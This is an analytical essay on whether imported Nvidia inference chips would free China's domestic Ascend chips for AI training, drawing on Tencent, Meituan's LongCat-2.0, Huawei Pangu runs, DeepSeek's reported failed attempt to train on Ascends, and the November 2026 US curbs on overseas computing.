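In May 2025, a month after Washington stopped sales of the H20, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train models for "a few more generations", according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. For its growing inference needs, he said, Tencent could improve its software and use other chips, either made in China or still legal to import.

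Lau described Tencent keeping its best chips for training and serving models with whatever else it could get, including imports, which is the policy the claim attributes to Chinese companies. But he treated domestic chips, imported chips and better software as alternatives, so a lack of imports would not by itself have forced Tencent to take chips away from training.

That November, when chips were scarce, Lau said that Tencent put its own needs ahead of renting chips to cloud customers, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans)* (2026) records that in May 2026 the company expected spending to rise in the second half of the year as more Chinese-designed chips became available. By August its quarterly capital spending had nearly tripled in a year, to 51.8 billion yuan. Tencent's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings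 Call Transcript* (2026) attributes the increase to better models, inference for its office and coding assistants, and demand from cloud customers, for whom it was still short of capacity.

On 18 November 2026 the managers discussed how new US restrictions on overseas computing would affect them. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said Tencent's cloud business mainly ran inference and could run it on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, Ganglani reports. Lau agreed that domestic suppliers should be able to cover inference, but said the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's own model, would take longer to train.

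Tencent's managers wanted to reassure investors about cloud revenue, so they may have made inference sound easier than it is. They had no such motive for announcing a delay to Hunyuan. If domestic chips could readily replace the Nvidia chips Tencent was losing, the company could have moved some of its domestic chips from serving to training and avoided at least part of the delay. Either domestic chips are poor substitutes in the short term or, as Mitchell's remark suggests, Tencent has few to move. In both cases, imports that freed Tencent's domestic chips would add little to its training.

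Tencent has found another use for spare capacity. Mitchell said that the number of tokens the company could generate with a fixed set of chips had risen dramatically in recent months, and Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng, said that it was assigning more computing power to paid model services and GPU rental. The Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026) suggests in *小微日活3000万* that more efficient inference left Tencent with computing power to sell. An imported chip would also give Tencent spare capacity, and part of that could go to customers too.

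### Training abroad and serving at home

Chinese companies also train on Nvidia chips outside China. Until November 2026, US rules controlled where a chip went but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, as investor Stephen Wu explained to AFP. White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in summer 2026 that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) describes overseas rental as a crucial workaround for companies wanting to train the most advanced models.

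A company that trains in Johor and serves users in Shanghai has two separate sets of chips. Importing H20s to Shanghai can free the chips that serve users there, but those chips cannot join the Johor cluster. To train on them, the company would have to build a second training cluster in China, probably from domestic chips, even though it has better ones abroad. It has little reason to do so as long as it can rent enough chips overseas.

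On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted this route. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres need one to supply substantial computing power to Chinese customers. 卫夕指北 gives the threshold for substantial computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would take more than a year to pre-train a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Chinese customers below the threshold can run experiments and do some serving, but not a large training run.

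The effects appeared within weeks. AsiaOne reports that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, and that Moonshot warned that losing overseas access could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent was withdrawing from some computing contracts it had already paid for. Its managers said it had less computing power available, both rented and self-built, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯高管谈最新收紧限制对AI影响* (2026).

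Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering giving domestic suppliers as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. AsiaOne's sources doubt that domestic makers can meet the demand, because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had trouble expanding and the new rules limit Chinese designers' access to factories abroad.

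The rule makes a chip freed up inside China more valuable, because the company can't rent a better one in Malaysia as easily as before. A developer that once ignored Ascends for training may now accept them. An inference chip that the United States allowed into China would therefore help Chinese training more than it would have a year earlier. That effect is hypothetical for now, since Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China by November.

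### What Beijing allows companies to buy

Nvidia needs US licences to export these chips, but the Chinese government also decides which ones companies may buy and where they may install them. It has used this power mainly to protect domestic chipmakers.

Gao reports that Beijing has urged technology companies not to use the H20. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Wang and Delach think the accusation was enough to deter buyers in critical infrastructure. This policy blocks the most favourable case for using imported inference chips to free Chinese ones for training. H20s already in China can keep running inference, but they have already freed any Chinese chips they were going to free.

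Each H200 purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Applicants have to state how many chips they need and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts believe Beijing wants to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

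If they are right, a company is more likely to get approval for H200s to train on than for H200s to serve with, since domestic chips can handle serving. The approval process would therefore discourage companies from serving on H200s to free domestic chips for training. Chinese training would lose little, because an H200 adds about as much when a company trains on it directly as when it frees domestic chips.

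Beijing also wants companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. It let ByteDance and Tencent bring in about 10,000 each in the summer of 2026 and told companies they could ship others to Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). An H200 in Hong Kong cannot join a training cluster on the mainland, but it could serve mainland users over the internet and free a chip there. This favours the swap in principle, since serving needs only small groups of chips, but Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run the licensed chips, which limits both training and serving there.

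State-funded data centres face stricter conditions. The government plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, and domestic companies are to supply at least 80 percent of the core technology, including chips. State procurement lists also favour Huawei and Cambricon. The quota therefore prevents imports from replacing many domestic chips in these data centres and freeing them for training. However, it may help free Nvidia chips for training. If a developer rents domestic chips in a state-funded data centre to serve its users, it can return its own Nvidia chips to training without importing anything.

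Private data centres face some limits too. Counterpoint Research reports that ByteDance is not allowed to install additional Nvidia GPUs in new data centres. Any imported GPUs would have to go into its existing data centres, where they might replace domestic chips that ByteDance could then move to a new site. If they replaced Nvidia chips instead, ByteDance could not use those to build a new training centre.

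Early in 2026, Beijing was also considering making companies buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order, according to Wang and Delach. A company that had to buy both would most sensibly train on the H200s and serve with the domestic chips. If it already served on H800s, 10,000 Ascend 910Cs could take over the work of about 10,500 of them at the speeds Zuo and colleagues report. The quota would therefore encourage companies to free Nvidia chips for training by serving with domestic ones, rather than the reverse.

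### Which chips could imports still release?

Imports can free Nvidia chips for training only at companies that still use good ones for serving. ByteDance is the most likely case, although it may be serving on H20s. Freeing Ant Group's H20s would gain nothing. Tencent says it runs inference on domestic chips, and DeepSeek has enough Ascends to do the same. Tencent could also take back some of the GPUs it rents to outside customers and use them for its own training, as its policy in 2025 suggests, but it doesn't need imports to do that.

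Domestic chips now fill much of the role the claim gives to imports, because they take over inference and leave Nvidia chips for training. Imports would help further mainly because Chinese factories can't make enough chips. If ByteDance wants to move its inference to Huawei or Cambricon chips but has to wait for them, buying H20s to run that inference could free its other Nvidia chips sooner. Beijing's advice against the H20 makes such a purchase unlikely.

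Imports could free many more domestic chips, because so many of them serve users. For now, companies would probably use the freed chips for post-training, smaller models and experiments. This would help Chinese developers but add little to their largest pre-training runs. Meituan is an exception, since it says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Alibaba and DeepSeek may follow, and the US rule on overseas computing gives other developers a strong reason to try training on domestic chips.

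## Can domestic chips taken off serving train large models?

Meituan, Huawei and China Telecom have all reported pre-training large models on Chinese accelerators, so these chips can train large models. Each company used thousands of chips of one type on a fast network. But chips freed from serving may be in small groups at different sites or come from several makers, and many of them would be useful only for post-training or small experiments.

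### What a training run needs

When a company serves a model, each group of chips holds its own copy and handles its own users' requests, so if one group fails, the others keep running. In a training run, all the chips contribute to the same parameter update, and none can start the next step until the rest have finished.

Training also takes far more memory than serving. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would fit on 13 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. During training, the chips must also store a gradient for each parameter (the correction computed in the latest step), a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, this comes to 25.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 of these chips, not counting intermediate results. *SLAI T-Rex* describes how engineers in Shenzhen post-trained this model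 on 910Cs while keeping some of these data in the host computers' memory and moving them to the chips in pieces.

When the engineers first measured their training run, communication took up 52 percent of the chips' working time. The chips exchanged data to share the calculations within a layer of the model, to pass results between chips holding successive layers, and to combine gradients from groups working on different data. Serving a large model also requires the first two kinds of exchange, but among far fewer chips, and it never involves gradients.

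Serving software also has no backward pass, which calculates these gradients. In the Shenzhen run, the backward pass through DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier text relevant to each token, took 17 percent of all calculation time, more than any other operation. The arithmetic units it relied on were busy for less than a tenth of that time. To raise utilisation from about 12 to 34 percent, the engineers had to restructure the code for such operations to suit the Ascend and divide work better among the chips. A company that has only served models on Ascends will not have done this work.

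Finally, the cluster has to keep running when chips fail. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a server with eight chips would lose one about every seven months, while a cluster of 50,000 would lose one every 53 minutes. Each failure can stop the whole run until the software has replaced the chip and restarted from the last saved copy of the model.

### Scattered and mixed chips

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, reports that the company trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and that one full forward and backward pass took 17.2 seconds. If half of those chips had been in another city, the two sites would have had to exchange gradients for the whole model after every pass. At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.4 terabytes, which would take 115 seconds to send over a line carrying 100 gigabits per second. Ten such lines would cut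 the time to 11 seconds, about two thirds as long as the pass itself. The sites could exchange gradients less often, but the model might then learn less from the same amount of computation.

A company could instead move its servers to one place, but it would need a building with enough power and a new network to connect them. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's large systems use about 23 megawatts. At that rate, 50,000 would need about 72 megawatts.

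Chips from different makers are even harder to combine, because they use different software, communication systems and number formats. Cunningham lists an estimated 142,000 accelerators that Cambricon shipped in 2025, about 52,000 that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered by mid-year, and more than 10,000 from Biren. Together these are four times as many chips as Meituan reported using, but they do not form a proportionally larger cluster. Chinese platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can send separate jobs to different kinds of chips, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single large model across several makers' chips.

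Government quotas can create such mixtures within one building. *NVIDIA's GPU Software Makes Chinese Efforts To Switch To Domestic AI Chip* (Zafar) reports that publicly funded AI data centres must use at least 50 percent domestic chips. If a data centre meets this quota with half Huawei and half Nvidia chips, it has two half-size clusters for a large training run instead of one full-size cluster.

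### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

As of 17 June 2026, Shen knew of no leading Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026). Thirteen days later, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan pre-trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens over "millions of accelerator-days", according to its model card. Meituan never had to return to an earlier saved version because training had gone wrong.

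The model card describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of specialised AI chips on a fast network. Meituan's launch post puts the number of chips at more than 50,000 and says each device has much less memory than Nvidia's H800. *LongCat 2.0* (Nugraha, 2026) points out that the post names no chipmaker and never calls the chips Chinese, and that Meituan has published no technical paper. However, a company statement quoted in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* calls them domestic.

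Cunningham's estimate of 10^25 operations follows from these figures. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the total is 6 times 48 billion times 35 trillion. Cunningham assumed that Meituan used Huawei's older Ascend 910B at 30 percent utilisation, and calculated that 50,000 of them would need about 33 days. Cunningham also allowed for interruptions by assuming that the run made progress 40 to 75 percent of the time, which gives a range of 27 to 51 days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, gives the duration as more than a month, so the claim is at least consistent with this estimate.

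Cunningham ruled out the newer 910C because it has 128 gigabytes of memory, more than the H800's 80. However, according to *StrataCL* (2026), each of the 910C's two processors has 64 gigabytes. The Shenzhen engineers planned their training around 64 gigabytes per device, and if Meituan counted the same way, the 910C fits its description. Meituan's superpods hold up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system has 48 servers with eight 910Cs each, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*. Tabbit adds that Meituan's post acknowledges HCCL, Huawei's communication library.

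Each 910C contains two processors, so if the 50,000 "chips" are single processors, Meituan had 25,000 910Cs, with the same total speed as 50,000 910Bs. If they are complete 910Cs, the run would have taken about 17 days under Cunningham's assumptions. Training took more than a month, so the cluster would have been about half as productive as Cunningham assumed. Meituan's model card and launch post do not settle this, although *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, cites a Chinese article's figure of over 30 percent utilisation.

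LongCat-2.0 is strong evidence that domestic chips can pre-train a very large model, but weaker evidence that chips bought for serving can. Meituan arranged its machines for this run, which it says raised training speed by about 30 percent, and added software to detect random memory errors and route around broken connections. But Meituan also serves the finished model on superpods. A superpod taken off serving already has a fast internal network, so a company with many of them at one site would mainly need to connect them to each other and install training software.

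### Huawei and China Telecom

Huawei had reported a run of about the same size more than a year earlier. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes pre-training a 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so the calculation used for LongCat gives 1.07×10^25 operations. Utilisation was above 52 percent, up from about 43 percent before the last round of software improvements. If each chip had half the 910C's arithmetic speed, the run would have taken about eleven weeks without interruptions.

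The mixture-of-experts model in *Pangu Ultra MoE* is a better guide to what other developers could expect, because DeepSeek and Meituan use the same kind of design. Such models spread each token's work over several chips, which adds communication. Huawei reached 30 percent utilisation on about 6,000 chips, up from 18.9 percent on about 4,000. The run on Nvidia B300s in *Beam Model Technical Report* reached 21 percent, or 18 percent after allowing for slow restarts. The Ascend's main handicap is its lower peak speed rather than low utilisation.

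Huawei's engineers know these chips better than any customer does, and they could design the model to suit the hardware. They simulated about 10,000 possible designs and chose one that ran well on Ascends. A developer that ports an existing design to Ascends may get something closer to the 18.9 percent that Huawei started with, or the 12 percent in Shenzhen.

China Telecom has since pre-trained a model on 910Cs. Its Xing4.1-Preview, released in November 2026, has 285 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company used 8,192 chips. *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the company's researchers redesigned the model to suit the processor. This is the clearest evidence that a company other than Huawei can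 pre-train a fairly large model on the 910C itself, the chip most likely to be freed from serving.

### Post-training and small experiments

Post-training can use far fewer chips. In June 2026 a group that included Huawei and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute said it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs, updating every parameter. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* objected that the announcement gave no measure of efficiency and did not show that the chips could pre-train such a model. The institute's *SLAI T-Rex*, published the following month, reported the 34 percent utilisation figure but still did not show that the chips could handle pre-training. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens, while the institute's fine-tuning stage used about 10,000 selected examples.

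A thousand 910Cs fill fewer than three CloudMatrix384 systems. A company could take that many off serving at a single site, which would be enough for this kind of post-training but far too few for a run like LongCat's. Reinforcement learning is even more flexible, since much of the work is generating answers, as in serving.

Experiments can use even fewer chips. Before its main run, Huawei tested its performance predictions by training a model with 4.2 billion parameters on 128 Ascend chips (16 servers of eight). Many sites that serve users could free 128 chips. Those chips could also train small models such as image generators, or run the evaluations that developers use to compare versions of a model.

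### DeepSeek's failed run and the cost of switching

In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascends and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Tom's Hardware lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. To train on Ascends freed by imports, a company would have to do what DeepSeek, one of China's most capable developers, tried and failed to do.

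Huawei had published its Pangu results only months before, so the chips' arithmetic speed cannot have been the only problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, DeepSeek had built its software around CUDA, and the authorities had reportedly persuaded it to switch. Unlike DeepSeek, Huawei controlled both the model's design and the software.

A Chinese newspaper reported on 3 November that DeepSeek would try again to train on Huawei Ascend chips with its next model, V5, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The report came two weeks before the United States restricted overseas computing, so the plan was probably not a reaction to the new rule. The plan suggests that DeepSeek expects the earlier problems to be manageable, though political pressure could again be part of the reason. A completed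 V5 trained on Ascend chips would be much better evidence that they can train large models.

Even a successful switch is expensive. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) summarises an August South China Morning Post article in which a researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Ascends could add at least 50 percent to a project's time and cost. Moving a widely used open model might take a few developers several extra weeks. A difficult migration of a closed system could occupy about ten engineers for more than half a year.

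Five engineer-years cost little compared with a cluster of thousands of accelerators, so the delay probably matters more than the wages. Much of the work only has to be done once, so it may be worthwhile for a company that imports enough chips to free 20,000 Ascends, but not for one that can free only a few hundred. Once a company has working training software, Ascends it frees later will take much less work to use. AI may also reduce the work by taking over some of the programming. The Shenzhen engineers built an AI agent, AuraKernel, to rewrite the slowest programs for the Ascend.

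### How released chips can help a run they cannot join

Cunningham estimates that the final pre-training run may account for a fifth or less of the computation that goes into a new model. The rest goes to testing designs and data, training smaller versions, extending the length of text the model can handle, and post-training. Domestic chips can do some of this work, which leaves more time on the best cluster for the main run. DeepSeek was already doing this in 2025, training some models on Huawei chips and keeping Nvidia chips for its largest, according to a report cited by the Taipei Times (2025).

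Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 H800s and spends a fifth of their time on final training runs. Suppose also that imported chips free enough Ascends from serving to do the work of 4,000 H800s. That would take about 5,300 Ascend 910Cs at the same utilisation as the H800s, or 10,500 at half that utilisation. If the Ascends did half of the laboratory's other work, the share of H800 time available for final runs would rise from 20 to 60 percent.

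Tripling the final run would be optimistic, because a larger run usually needs more preparation. If the laboratory keeps the same ratio of preparation to final training, its final run can grow by 40 percent, exactly as much as if the Ascends had joined the H800 cluster. At that ratio, the released chips could do up to four times as much work as the H800s before the laboratory ran out of preparatory work for them.

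The gain is smaller if results do not carry over between chips. Testing a new number format on Ascends may not show how the format will behave on Nvidia hardware. Engineers also have to maintain two sets of software. Results from experiments with training data should carry over more easily because they depend less on the chip.

### What share of released chips is usable?

Low utilisation does not reduce the usable share, because the training capacity calculation accounts for it separately. There is no public count of serving chips in large clusters of one chip type, so the ranges below are judgements based on the runs described above.

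| Chips released from serving | Usable in large pre-training runs | Usable in any training work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800s and smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | Some are in small groups |
| Ascend 910Cs in superpods at large sites | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Training software and experience |
| Ascends in small groups at many sites | 0 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Network between sites |
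| Other Chinese accelerators | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Software and mixed types |

If half of the Ascends that serve users are in superpods at large sites, the usable share for Ascends as a whole is about 0.2 to 0.45 for pre-training and 0.5 to 0.75 for all training. Some of these chips belong to cloud companies or business customers, which could push the shares towards the lower end of these ranges. Alibaba's own chips may have a higher usable share than the last row shows, if its chief executive is right that they can train the largest models.

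A company can also choose which domestic chips to take off serving. Imported H20s can serve users in groups of 16 almost anywhere, so a sensible buyer would first use them to replace the Ascends at its largest superpod site and leave its scattered Ascends serving. The share of freed Ascends usable for training would then be near the top of the range for the first imports and lower for later ones.

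At the measured serving speeds, the break-even point for H20s that replace 910Cs is 45 to 57 percent. The Ascends' usable share for pre-training is 20 to 45 percent, which is too low, or at best just enough if every H20 takes over existing work. For training of all kinds, the swap could come out ahead, but only if at least 60 percent of the H20s' output replaces work that Ascends were already doing. Replacing H800s is more promising, with a break-even point of 41 percent. Even for pre-training, that swap comes out ahead if enough of the H20s' output replaces existing work, and the minimum share needed is between 46 and 82 percent.

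## Do imported chips release others, or serve more users?

The release fraction is the share of an imported chip's serving output that takes over work existing chips were doing. It depends more on the company's customers than on the chip.

### How a company divides its chips

Serving users brings in fees and subscriptions now, while training improves the next model, which should earn more later. In either use, each additional chip usually adds less than the one before, because the company serves its best customers and runs its most promising experiments first. A sensible company therefore moves chips between the two until one more would be worth as much in serving as in training.

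The ten-chip company from the earlier example, with six chips serving and four training, imports three more that serve equally well. If its demand is fixed, extra serving capacity is worthless, so it moves three older chips to training and the release fraction is 1. If it can instead sell any amount of serving at the same good price, a seventh serving chip earns as much as the sixth, while a fifth training chip would add less than the fourth. All three imports therefore serve new users, and the release fraction is 0.

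Most companies fall in between, because they can find more users but have to cut prices or accept less profitable ones. Suppose each extra serving chip is worth *s* less than the one before, and each extra training chip is worth *t* less. If the company keeps the two uses in balance,

release fraction = s ÷ (s + t).

If *s* is $200 a month and *t* is $100, the release fraction is two thirds. Two older chips move to training, and serving has a net gain equivalent to one older chip. One more chip is then worth $200 a month less in each use than before, so the company has no reason to move any others.

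In a growing market, a released chip may be one that stays in training. If a company imports two chips to serve new users instead of taking two from training, training has two more chips than it would have had without the imports. Rising demand therefore doesn't by itself imply a low release fraction. The fraction depends on whether, without imports, the company would have taken chips from training to serve the new users or turned those users away.

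Economists who study foreign aid face the same problem, because they have to compare a government's spending with what it would have spent without the aid. Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, call a loan for one sector fully fungible if the government treats it like any other revenue. They found that in 14 developing countries, a dollar lent for transport and communications raised spending there by 92 cents, while a dollar lent for energy raised energy spending by only 36 cents. Loans for agriculture had no measurable effect on agricultural spending. Such estimates depend heavily on method, and Van de Sijpe (2013), in *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?*, found less substitution in education and health than many earlier studies had. Even with full fungibility, the release fraction can be below 1, because a government that treats aid for schools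 as ordinary revenue still spends some of it on schools. Similarly, a company that treats an imported chip like any other may still use most of its output for new users.

### Queues, outages and price rises

Zhipu has the best-documented shortage. Existing users of its coding product were already having performance problems when it capped new sign-ups in January 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Computing constraints force Z.ai to restrict sign-ups for new AI product*. On 12 February it raised prices for new subscribers by at least 30 percent, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. It released its GLM-5 model the same day, and demand again exceeded capacity. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) describes queues and slow responses even after Zhipu had expanded its clusters of domestic chips several times.

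Other companies had similar trouble. In April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that major developers and cloud providers were limiting access and raising prices. An AI-generated summary published with the article adds that Alibaba Cloud had stopped selling its basic coding package, and that Tencent's and Baidu's clouds had set quotas for heavy users. In July, Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions after requests for its Kimi K3 model nearly filled its cluster within 48 hours of launch, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026).

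DeepSeek's service failures are weaker evidence of a capacity shortage. Asia Society treats these frequent problems as a sign of overloaded chips, and Caixin's summary mentions an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March. But a software fault could also cause an outage, whereas a company that turns away paying customers has almost certainly run short of capacity.

These shortages are compatible with either a high or a low release fraction. A company that turns users away while training a new model has chosen not to move its training chips to serving. If it values the two uses about equally, it would give the next chip to the waiting users. If it values training more and is serving only the subscribers it has already promised to serve, it would use an imported chip for serving and return an older one to training, and the queue would remain.

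A company's use of its most recent new chips is a better guide to how it would use imported ones. Zhipu added domestic chips several times and still had a queue, so it probably used most of them to serve users. Moonshot said it would devote all its available computing resources to current subscribers. If those resources included chips from its training clusters, the first effect of imports would have been to let those chips return to training.

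Alibaba's researchers have said that serving users competes directly with research for computing power. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared Chinese and American laboratories. He said that OpenAI and others put huge amounts of computing into research on the next generation, while for his team "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute", as translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) quotes him more mildly as saying that meeting demand takes "most" of the resources, and mentions similar views at Tencent and Zhipu.

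Lin's remark partly supports the claim about released chips, because it shows that serving takes computing power his team would like to use for research. But it also suggests that customers come first. If Alibaba has customers waiting, it may use an imported chip to serve them rather than to free another chip for research.

### How quickly demand could absorb imports

Official figures show rapid growth in Chinese use of AI. Daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). The Fujian provincial government (2026) reports that daily use reached 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026. Zheng Weimin of the Chinese Academy of Engineering told Global Times (2026) that the industry was turning from a "model training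 factory" into a "token production factory".

By a rough calculation, 100,000 H20s could cover only two weeks to three and a half months of this growth. At the measured serving speeds, they do the work of 35,000 to 43,000 Ascend 910Cs. Cunningham's estimates for DeepSeek imply that an Ascend processes 190 to 300 million tokens a day with the large V4-Pro model, or roughly 700 million to 1.1 billion if most requests go to the lighter V4-Flash. The H20s could therefore process 7 to 46 trillion tokens a day. Daily use in China grew by about 13 trillion tokens each month in early 2026.

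Token counts overstate the need for chips, because better software lets the same chips produce more tokens. Demand can also grow without new users. According to Caixin's summary, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that AI agents need tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. A company could therefore use imported chips to give existing subscribers longer answers or more capable agents, without freeing any of its other chips for training.

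Growth slowed from more than 200 percent in the second half of 2025 to 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026. A shortage of chips may explain some of this, since Zhipu and others were rationing their services at the time. If so, companies were leaving some demand unmet and would have used imported chips largely to meet it.

### Idle data centres and Huawei's memory supply

Some Chinese data centres are reportedly idle even though Zhipu and Moonshot are turning customers away. The scattered GPUs left over from 2023, which Somala describes, probably can't handle the waiting requests, because otherwise the two companies would have little reason to refuse customers.

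But one company can have idle chips while another is short of them, and small groups of chips cannot run the largest models. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 1,600 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, while a server with eight H800s has 640. An isolated server could still run smaller models, but token use has grown more than a hundredfold since the start of 2025, so companies are probably already using most of the idle chips suited to this work.

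Any remaining idle chips lower the value of imports, which help a company only where those chips are too old, too scattered or too expensive to run.

Chinese companies also cannot order enough new domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on production. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity.

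| Ascend chip | Expected output in 2026 | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM | 1.6 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 3.2 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 4.0 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 4.0 |

Half of these chips are therefore 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing prompts and which have only two fifths of the H20's memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out this year. Chips that generate answers quickly, as Nvidia's H20 and H200 do, will stay scarce even as total chip production grows.

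About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Together they have about three quarters of the memory bandwidth and two thirds of the arithmetic speed of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. If they all arrived at once, they could clear many of the queues, and the last chips would then have a much higher release fraction than the first.

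### A plausible release fraction

No Chinese company publishes how it divides new chips between serving and training, so any figure is a judgement. One simple assumption is that a company divides new capacity the same way as existing capacity. Under that assumption, if "most" or "the vast majority" in Lin's remark means that serving takes 60 to 90 percent of capacity, 10 to 40 percent of each imported chip's output would release other chips for training.

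A fraction between 0.1 and 0.4 seems reasonable for the leading developers in 2026. It could be lower for a company with a long queue, such as Zhipu. It could be close to 1 for a bank that runs a model only for its own staff, but such a company rarely trains large models. It could also be high for a developer that regards its next model as urgent and already takes chips from training whenever demand rises.

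At these release fractions, H20s usually add more to training by training directly than by releasing other chips. At the measured speeds, releasing other chips adds more only if the release fraction is at least 0.6 when H20s replace 910Cs, or about 0.4 when they replace H800s.

The exception is serving very long texts in small batches, where the H20's serving ratio approaches 1.25 and the required release fraction falls to between 0.2 and 0.3. Coding agents often work with long texts, so they could make the swap worthwhile if companies served them in small batches.

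At the measured speeds, 100,000 H20s would move about 1,800 to 13,000 910Cs to training, assuming a release fraction of 0.1 to 0.4 and the usable shares given earlier for all training. Even the lower number exceeds the roughly 1,000 chips the Shenzhen group used to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the higher number is still far smaller than the cluster Meituan used for LongCat-2.0.

### What happened when supply changed

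If imported chips free many others for training, a sudden change in imports should change how much companies train. Four such changes since 2025 may provide a test.

The first was in April 2025, when the US stopped H20 sales. Somala reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Nvidia had made more than 1 million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. At that rate, China missed out on about 250,000 chips before Nvidia announced in July that it would receive licences. According to IFP, Chinese regulators then blocked H20 imports, so few may have arrived afterwards either.

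Chinese token use nevertheless more than tripled between the end of June and the end of December. Companies had stockpiles, more efficient software and growing supplies of domestic chips, so they could expand serving without new H20s. Nobody has published figures showing whether they also diverted chips from training. Rationing can't clearly be attributed to the stoppage, because Chinese companies, including the video platform Kuaishou (Fortune, 2024), were already limiting access in June 2024, while H20s were still arriving.

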